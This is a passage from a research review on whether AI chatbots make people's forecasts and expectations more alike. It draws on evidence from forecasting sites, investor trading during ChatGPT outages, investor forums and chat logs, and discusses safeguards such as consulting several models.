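ChatGPT could also have strongly influenced a few forecasters while barely moving the community as a whole. If one forecaster in ten had asked ChatGPT and moved 30% of the way to its answer, the community's average would have moved 3% of the way, which is close to Spiro's estimate. But Metaculus reports a median, which a few members might not shift at all. Its forecasters were also unusually skilled and much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot.

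The timing also weakens the test. ChatGPT was only two months old in February 2023, and Spiro measured its influence using forecasts he collected from newer models in 2025. If the original ChatGPT would have given different probabilities, he looked for movement towards the wrong numbers. At most, the study shows that a skilled crowd did not move far towards forecasts like the newer models' in ChatGPT's first months.

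Spiro found no fall in the variance of the community's forecasts either. However, this variance measures how much the community's forecasts differ from one question to another, so it would fall if, for instance, every forecast drifted towards 50%. Individual forecasters could have come to agree much more closely on each question without changing it, so the result is weak evidence about how much individuals disagree.

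He then compared the pattern of human errors across five subjects with the models' pattern. If forecasters were absorbing the models' biases, the two patterns should have become more alike after the launch, but their correlation fell from 0.87 to −0.28. On technology questions before the launch, people and models both overestimated the chance of events by 25 percentage points.

Neither correlation is reliable, because each is calculated from only five averages. The pre-launch technology average comes from 16 questions, and leaving it out would lower the pre-launch correlation from 0.87 to about 0.55. The post-launch health average comes from six questions. Spiro tested the change in the correlation and found that it could easily be due to chance.

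Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but he scored people and models against the same outcomes, so if several expected inventions failed to appear for reasons nobody foresaw, both would look too optimistic about technology even if neither had learned from the other. If Spiro is right, a person who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may hear their own mistake repeated and become more confident in it. Researchers would struggle to detect this by looking for new biases, because the person's bias would stay the same.

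### What happens to trading when ChatGPT fails

Investors consult chatbots more openly than Metaculus forecasters do, and they leave better records of doing so. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 private investors and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mostly to gather and interpret information. HEC Paris describes a study of more than 1.7 million queries about shares on one of China's largest AI platforms, which investors used to research companies and think through their decisions.

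WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that soon after ChatGPT's release, private investors' trades began to line up with its positive or negative reading of company information. This alignment almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages. One of the researchers points out that if something other than ChatGPT had caused the alignment, it should have continued during the outages.

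In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) examined 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each share, the study compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, which removes lasting differences between companies and the daily rhythm of trading. During outages, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The drop remained when the study excluded days with company news, inflation figures or interest rate decisions.

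Roughly one trade in 16 therefore seems to have depended on ChatGPT working at that moment. ChatGPT's full influence could be greater, because some investors may have switched to a rival chatbot during the outage. The count also omits trades in which ChatGPT changed only whether the investor bought or sold.

The study's main claim is that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. It doesn't measure beliefs directly but infers disagreement from unusually heavy trading in a share, on the reasoning that people who agree about a share's value have less reason to trade it with each other. Three such measures of disagreement rose during ChatGPT outages. Share prices also moved together less during outages, when a single common factor accounted for 11.4% of five-minute price movements across the market, compared with 17.0% at the comparison times.

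Another result fits the claim less well. If ChatGPT pushed people to the same side of the market, the imbalance between buying and selling should be larger when ChatGPT is working than during outages. The size of the imbalance did not differ significantly, although it fluctuated more during outages.

Xiaoxue He also examines whether the shared beliefs were accurate. When ChatGPT was available, shares that private investors sold heavily tended to keep falling for some minutes and then recover over the following days, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. Most of the differences between outages and ordinary times in this analysis are statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and buying showed no similar pattern. The overreaction was weaker for companies with plenty of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT had more varied material to draw on.

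Prices were also less volatile during outages. Volatility specific to single companies fell by 12.1%, while volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%, as would be expected from a shared source of error.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), an earlier outage study, reached a more favourable conclusion from some of the same facts. According to Singapore Management University, the study found that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that individual trades moved prices less and returns varied less during outages, which they interpret as a fall in well-informed trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run.

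Both studies find that prices are calmer without ChatGPT, but they differ on whether the missing trades reflected real information or a shared mistake. A crowd of buyers moves prices whether it is right or wrong, so calmer prices can't settle the question. A better test is whether price changes last, since those based on real information should persist and those based on a shared mistake should reverse.

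Both studies may be right about different investors. Xiaoxue He isolates private investors' trades, whereas Cheng, Lin and Zhao include all investors and find a larger drop in trading for shares owned by institutions that trade often. Professionals may also benefit more from the technology. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than non-adopters, after adjusting for risk, and that prices became more efficient. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. The same chatbot could therefore help professionals correct prices while private investors' shared errors distort them.

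Outages are also short. People can't get new answers from ChatGPT during one, but they still remember what they learned from it the week before. A slow change in what people expect from the stock market would therefore continue through an outage, and the comparison would miss it. Longer interruptions are rare, though Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research that used the ban and found that financial analysts produced less information when they used ChatGPT less.

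### Investors who adopt an assistant

Trading records from exchanges don't show who consulted a chatbot or what it told them. Baldinger had access to both. A US wealth management platform, Mezzi, introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and she linked investors' questions and the assistant's answers to their later trades and holdings. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, describes the data as about 70,000 pairs of questions and answers, together with several years of records from the investors' accounts at different institutions. (Gupta supervised the research, so his enthusiasm for it isn't independent evidence.)

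Investors began using the assistant at different times, which allows a comparison that economists call staggered difference-in-differences. In an invented example, index funds' share of purchases rises from 33% to 43% among investors who adopt the assistant, and from 33% to 36% over the same months among investors who haven't adopted it yet. Something other than the assistant probably explains the three-point rise in both groups, so the estimated effect is the remaining seven points.

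The real effect was a 7.6 percentage point increase in index funds' share of new purchases. This is about 23% of the earlier average, so the share rose from about 33% to about 41%. The increase appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later.

The shift improved most investors' prospects. An index fund spreads money over a whole market, while a portfolio of a few shares carries extra risk that brings no extra expected return. Baldinger measures poor diversification by the return an investor gives up at a given level of risk. Adopting the assistant reduced this loss by 0.43 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified. On a $100,000 portfolio, the gains are $430 and $1,010 a year.

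The investors with the worst portfolios improved them the most, so the gap between investors narrowed while they became better off. Convergence can therefore help individuals when the shared advice is sound. But the investors' expectations may have changed less than their portfolios. An investor can still believe that a favourite company will do well while accepting that putting everything into it is a bad idea.

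Someone might also start using an assistant in the same month they decide to invest more sensibly, in which case the decision would explain the change in their purchases. The two groups' purchases did not diverge before adoption, which rules out a gradual change in attitude but not a sudden one. The platform, Mezzi, inadvertently provided a further check when it rewrote the assistant's standing instructions in December 2025 to encourage specific recommendations, then reversed the change in January 2026.

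| Period | Answers that recommend buying a specific investment | Change in funds' share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 18% | – |
| New instructions | 33% | Up 8 points |
| After the reversal | 6% | Down 8 points |

No individual investor chose these dates, so a personal change of mind can't explain why purchases rose and fell with the recommendations. Many investors sell losing shares for tax reasons or top up retirement accounts in December and January, but only a large seasonal effect could produce this pattern by itself.

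Gupta reports that investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of answers that recommended buying, though some would have made those purchases anyway. Investors were more likely to act when the answer discussed their own holdings, while other personal information made no detectable difference. In the political experiments, by contrast, tailoring added little. Unlike a voter's age, which usually affects only how an argument is presented, an investor's holdings can change what the best advice is.

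Personal reasoning did not lead to varied conclusions. Of the assistant's recommendations, 54% were for a single Vanguard fund that covers the whole US stock market. The fund holds thousands of companies, so the failure of one would do its investors little harm, but if the assistant is too optimistic about American shares in general, they would all lose money together. Index investors also rely on other people to research companies and keep prices reasonable. A few thousand people switching to index funds doesn't threaten that, but a large part of the public switching might.

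The benefit also depends on what the user asks. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several LLMs to recommend stocks. The models produced undiversified portfolios of large companies, stocks with high recent returns and firms prominent in the media. These portfolios did not clearly beat the market once returns were adjusted for the kinds of shares held. Users who ask which stocks to buy may all end up with the same few well-known companies, when a general question about how to invest might have led them to an index fund.

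### AI-written opinion on investor forums

Investors can also encounter chatbot output in what other people post. Hirshleifer and colleagues compared two online forums from June 2022 to December 2024. On Seeking Alpha, paid contributors write investment articles, and a team of more than 60 editors reviews each one before publication. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit community known for risky bets and memes, anyone can post without review. The researchers used detection software to estimate the probability that AI had written each item. The average probability rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to a peak of 13.7% on Seeking Alpha in late 2023, and to 7.1% on WallStreetBets by the end of 2024.

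The study measures how positive or negative the comments on a post were, and how much they differed. This comes closer to measuring the spread of opinion than trading volume does. In the ten days after AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha, the spread of opinion in the comments was 10% lower than average. It did not fall significantly on WallStreetBets.

On WallStreetBets, the mood of an AI post predicted the mood of its comments, which did not happen on Seeking Alpha. WallStreetBets commenters seem to have moved in the same direction without agreeing more with each other. Commenters on Seeking Alpha did come to agree more, perhaps because the article gave them facts that settled some of their disagreements.

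The consequences for prices differed in the same way. Shares returned 0.35% in the week after very optimistic AI articles on Seeking Alpha, and prices did not fall back afterwards. AI posts on WallStreetBets preceded heavier trading, greater volatility and more frequent price spikes. In the week after such a post, the odds of an extreme, lottery-like jump were 44% higher than average.

None of this establishes that AI caused the differences. Writers on WallStreetBets were 44% to 55% more likely to use AI after heavy buying by private investors, so the excitement may have come first and produced both the AI posts and the price spikes. Seeking Alpha contributors used AI more for companies with little news or analyst coverage, and were 22% more likely to use it when they hadn't covered a company in the previous six months. Readers may agree more after any decent article about an obscure company.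 The forums also have different readers and rules, and editors may have removed the worst AI articles before anyone could react.

### Variety in chat logs and public text

Chat logs record what people say to a chatbot over months or years, so they could reveal a slow narrowing of people's ideas that studies of outages would miss. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* tests its proposed feedback loop between people and LLMs on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. It measures the variety of concepts in the users' messages. If the loop narrows ideas, variety should drop when a new model arrives.

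The researchers found sudden, lasting drops in variety after the release of new GPT versions trained on more recent human data. In some cases, however, variety rose over time. They suggest that users may have learned to make better use of LLMs' capabilities, but leave open how such exploration interacts with the feedback loop.

The drops could also have simpler explanations. A new version that is better at programming could attract programmers, or lead existing users to ask for more help with code. Users' messages would then contain a narrower range of concepts even though nobody had changed their mind. The suddenness of the drops fits this explanation at least as well as a feedback loop, because a new version can change who uses a service within days, while people presumably take longer to absorb its ideas. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by following the same users across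 a release and comparing only messages on the same subject.

Even a drop among the same users would be hard to connect with expectations, because people with opposite expectations can ask the same question. Someone who asks "Will house prices fall next year?" may be sure that they will or sure that they won't.

Research on public text has a similar problem. Sourati and co-authors (2026) review evidence that LLMs make people's language and reasoning more alike, but people can express opposite forecasts in the same style. If a thousand people use ChatGPT to polish posts about the economy, their vocabulary may become nearly uniform even if half predict a boom and half a slump. The forum study avoids this problem by measuring whether comments are positive or negative, but its results could reflect a change in who comments rather than a change in anyone's opinion.

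Experience with an older technology suggests that chat logs won't settle the question soon. Researchers have studied for years whether the recommendation systems of social media and video sites trap people in echo chambers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* notes that they have run randomized trials, simulations and observational studies, some with opposite results. It adds that reviews of this literature have reached no definite conclusion.

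### Careers and study

None of these studies followed anyone's choice of degree or career, so they provide no field evidence on whether chatbots' enthusiasm for AI jobs changes people's aspirations. Investors are easier to study because they act within minutes and exchanges record every trade. A student may discuss careers with a chatbot at 16, apply to university at 18 and start work at 22, while also hearing from parents, teachers and friends during those years.

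An outage of a few hours could hardly affect a student's choice of what to study, but the method that worked for investors might still work if schools introduced the same careers chatbot in different years. Researchers could then compare university applications from schools that already had the chatbot with those from schools still waiting for it, looking at how many students chose each subject and how varied the choices were. They would also need the students' conversations with the chatbot, because a rise in applications for AI degrees could come from the news as easily as from the chatbot.

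## Safeguards for varied expectations and the tests made of them

A safeguard can weaken any of the four links between a chatbot's answer and a population with more uniform expectations. For instance, consulting several models can make the answers less alike, and writing down a forecast before asking can make people less likely to adopt the chatbot's. Researchers have mostly tested such measures on forecasting accuracy, creative writing or one-off judgements, so their effect on how much public expectations vary is largely inferred.

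### Asking several models

Someone who distrusts a single chatbot can ask three and average the answers. This acts on the second link, and it helps to the extent that the models make different errors. If *k* equally accurate models have errors that correlate at *c*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

Given the correlation of 0.77 between rival chatbots, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). Spiro puts the number at about 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of models approaches infinity.

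| Error correlation | 3 models | 5 models | Endlessly many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

These numbers somewhat understate the benefit of asking three models, because part of the correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have foreseen. If each model's errors have a variance of 0.18, of which 0.08 is bad luck that affects every forecaster equally, the avoidable errors correlate at only 0.59. Three models are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, which is still only a small improvement over one.

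Choosing models for their differences works better. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They scored every combination of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

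Grok 4 ranked only third for accuracy on its own, but leaving it out of the combination lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, since the two were nearly interchangeable. The differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the winning combination using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates the result.

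Combining models well also requires a record of their past forecasts, which ordinary users don't have. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, put questions from the prediction market Manifold to 15 models without web search. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training text ended, the simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A formula with model weights fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241. The weights tracked how independent each model's errors were and were almost unrelated to its accuracy.

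But much of that gain may come simply from avoiding extreme probabilities. A simpler formula that used only two of the models scored 0.243, and it can never give a probability above 73% or below 27%. On a larger set of questions, the betting market was about twice as accurate as the models' average, even when Douven used market prices from when the newest models' training text ended.

Models can also review each other's work. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revise their own. When all three had the same background information, the review made the group's median forecast about 4% more accurate. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve. The 4% gain was the only significant one in four comparisons, so it may be partly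 due to chance.

All these experiments combined the forecasts by formula, but a person with three chatbots has to weigh their answers alone. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on questions such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. With three advisers instead of one, people's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income and from about 64% to 68% on whether someone wanted a second date, but did not clearly change on whether defendants would reoffend. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task.

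Unanimous advice was persuasive even when it was wrong. On the income questions, people who began with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, and 60% of the time when one adviser agreed. Rival chatbots share many errors, so they may often agree on a wrong forecast. A user who checks three of them could then be more confident in it than a user who checks one.

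A second AI can also reduce the weight users give their own view. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then saw recommendations from two AI systems. In their final forecasts, they gave their own first answer a weight of 0.35 and the two systems a combined weight of 0.65. When they saw only the personal AI's recommendation, they moved about 41% of the way towards it, by a slightly different measure. If everyone saw the same recommendations, adding the second AI would therefore make their forecasts more alike, reducing the standard deviation by 65% instead of roughly 41%.

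Another person may be a better second source than another LLM. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested people and LLMs on 240 headlines that compared outcomes for demographic groups. The LLMs were more accurate than the people but far more likely to make the same mistakes as one another, and combining people and LLMs significantly improved performance.

### Answers that show more than one future

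A range of outcomes helps readers judge how much weight to give a forecast, so it acts on the third link. In the earlier arithmetic, the right weight was 0.9 for a chatbot whose typical error was a third as large as people's own, but it would be only 0.5 for one whose error was as large as theirs. If everyone used these weights, a tenth of the original dispersion would remain with the first chatbot and half with the second. The stated range must reflect the forecast's actual uncertainty, though, and GPT-4o's ranges for share returns were too narrow.

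Ranges might also keep people aware of what they don't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who see AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to say "I don't know", but AI advice still reduced that willingness by about as much. A chatbot that gives a 30% chance of recession at least includes some of the uncertainty in its answer.

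Other methods try to recover answers that training has made rare. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the one with more typical wording. Among equally good answers, training then raises each answer's original probability to a power γ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

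γ = 1 + α / β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one model. With that estimate and a β of 0.1, γ is 6.7, and two equally good answers that originally had probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at about 94% and 6%.

Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers, each with a probability. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before this training. It needs no retraining, and its only drawback is a longer reply. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better than simply asking for all the answers, so that simpler request may do as well.

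When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for names of US states, the probabilities the model gave closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. By the same logic, a model asked for five possible outcomes for the economy might give "recession" a probability that reflects how often people write about recessions. A user could easily mistake that number for the chance of a recession.

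A varied list also doesn't make answers differ between users, since everyone may receive the same list. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested separate sessions that each produced one product idea, much as if many people had each asked once, and diversity fell sharply. Repeatedly making the ideas bolder also reduced diversity. Diversity improved when people guided the exploration of the problem, but people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas.

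*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tests a tool that pushes answers away from what AI models usually produce. Sixteen people who regularly use AI for creative work compared versions of its output, and half of them put the strongest version among those they would most want to use. In the recommended range of settings, answers kept at least 82% of their original relevance. Losing some relevance is reasonable for an unusual story, but pushing a forecast away from the consensus makes it more original and quite possibly worse.

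Giving each user a randomly altered forecast would not help much either. It would make people's expectations differ slightly more, but any error common to all the forecasts would remain, and nobody would learn anything new. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, warn that asking a model to speak as different kinds of people can produce stereotypes instead of views those people hold. They add that answers too far from a model's usual output are more likely to contain made-up information.

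### Forming a view before asking

The car owner could write down a guess about next year's prices before opening the chatbot. This acts on the third link by giving people something to compare the answer with. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea on trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. One group judged each case before seeing an AI recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

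When the advice was misleading, people who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of giving a correct final answer. If 40% of the others had been right, for example, about 56% of those who judged first would have been. When the advice was good, judging first multiplied the odds by 0.82, which would lower an accuracy of 70% to about 66%. That loss could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a larger one.

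With these illustrative baselines, judging first improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is misleading. A good chatbot may mislead less often than that on many subjects, and the safeguard would then protect independence but slightly reduce accuracy. Experiments that plant many errors can therefore make trust look more foolish than it is. Collins makes a similar objection in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* to another experiment, which led workers to believe that an AI was 85% accurate and then deliberately reversed some of its predictions.

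Many people reject bad advice anyway. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* also varied whether people judged a defendant's guilt before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Only 25 of 150 people accepted a wrong assessment, so a better order could have helped only a few.

A stricter design keeps the person's judgement and the AI's separate throughout. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a person and an AI each judge a case alone. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides the case. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest, the resulting decisions were right 4.45 percentage points more often than those of people who received AI advice.

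The advantage came from cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time. The method needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the subject. A hospital might pay for a second person, and the car owner could ask a friend for a forecast without mentioning the chatbot's.

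Researchers can also use the guesses people make before consulting an AI. Each person may be right to rely on the AI, but its opinion can then count too heavily in the group's average. To correct for this, *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, an INSEAD working paper, proposes collecting forecasts before and after people see the AI's answer and using the first set to adjust the second.

In the earlier example of 100 independent people, each person should give the chatbot a weight of 0.9, but the best weight for their average was only about 0.08. If they first expect 5% inflation on average and the chatbot says 3%, their average falls to 3.2%. Someone who knows both averages can work out that the best group forecast is about 4.8%. In three laboratory experiments, the paper's version of this correction was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the people alone or the AI-assisted group.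 A central bank could apply it to household surveys by asking a question twice. People's own expectations would still converge, but the survey would keep the information in their first guesses.

People can also look for reasons why their first guess might be wrong, then guess again. Earlier research found that averaging two guesses from the same person can improve accuracy. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found that this benefit depends on whether people explicitly decide if their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. A chatbot prompt that asks people to consider the opposite would need testing, since a small change in wording could determine whether it helps.

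### Developers' rules

Developers can apply safeguards to every conversation, including conversations with people who would never bother to use safeguards themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, offer balanced perspectives where they are relevant, and be wary of promoting its own views. It says this is because a model that nudges everyone it talks to could affect society far more than an individual doing the same. OpenAI's Model Spec says the company's models should have no agenda of their own, take an objective point of view by default, and avoid flattering users.

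These rules act on the second and third links, but they are difficult to test because neither document defines how much influence is too much. The audits give some indirect evidence. Models from both companies overestimated salaries for AI jobs, which could reflect a shared error rather than promotion. Their answers to questions about the environment also changed with the user's job or politics, which is harder to reconcile with an objective point of view.

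A direct test could have people with opposing expectations ask a chatbot the same factual question, then compare the forecasts they receive. It could also count how often the chatbot asks for the user's own estimate or explains how to check the answer. But someone who wants a quick figure may find these habits irritating and switch to a chatbot that just gives one.

### Public measures

Spiro suggests that governments consider requiring people to disclose when they used AI for consequential forecasts, such as those behind public policy. Disclosure would help analysts avoid counting ten forecasts from one model as ten separate opinions. It might also weaken the third link, since investors moved less towards a forecast when it was labelled as AI, though the label's effect varied between groups. But as people use AI in more documents, readers will learn very little from a label that appears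 on nearly all of them.

Spiro also proposes checking for diversity when several organizations use AI to assess the same risks. For example, a regulator could ask banks for their past forecasts of loan losses and calculate how closely the errors correlate. Ten banks whose errors correlate at 0.77 count as only about 1.3 independent forecasters, even if each uses a different supplier. The check would mainly require record-keeping. Forcing some banks to change models would be riskier, because a less accurate model can add more error than its independence removes.

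Forecasting websites could publish the same kind of figure for their members and bots. Developers could also try to make their models' errors less alike, for instance by varying the training data. But a company earns little from being different if customers choose the chatbot that is most accurate on its own.

Public bodies can also improve what chatbots repeat. If a central bank publishes its forecast with a range and a plain record of its past errors, a chatbot with web search can quote all three. This takes little work and would help people who now get an out-of-date figure. But more answers would then rely on one institution's view, which can be wrong, so the record of errors and links to independent forecasts are important.

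### When added variety misleads

Variety is harmful when it gives weak views equal weight with strong ones. Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, so a chatbot that offers "three perspectives" on the cause would have to include claims that the evidence contradicts. If three sources give a true statement a probability of 98% and a chatbot adds a fourth that gives it 10%, the average falls to 76% and its squared error rises from 0.0004 to 0.058.

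Groups benefit from independent errors, not from disagreement for its own sake. Douven makes this distinction and cites forecasting data in which groups with more widely spread estimates made larger collective errors. A fourth source may improve the average if it has information the other three lack, but it usually won't if it merely disagrees with them.

Both developers try to avoid false balance. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to say so plainly where the evidence is clear, and OpenAI's Model Spec warns against giving weakly supported opinions too much attention. Someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and a chatbot that gets this wrong will get it wrong for millions of people. The decision is less crude if the chatbot gives probabilities instead of just listing views, because it can include an unlikely view and give it a 1% chance.

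A single subject can also contain both settled and open questions. The cause of global warming is settled, but how much warmer the world will be in 2080 depends partly on emissions decisions that people have not yet made, so an honest forecast has to be a range. The choice of remedies depends on values as well as evidence, so when chatbots suggest renewable energy but leave out social and economic reform, adding those options is not false balance.
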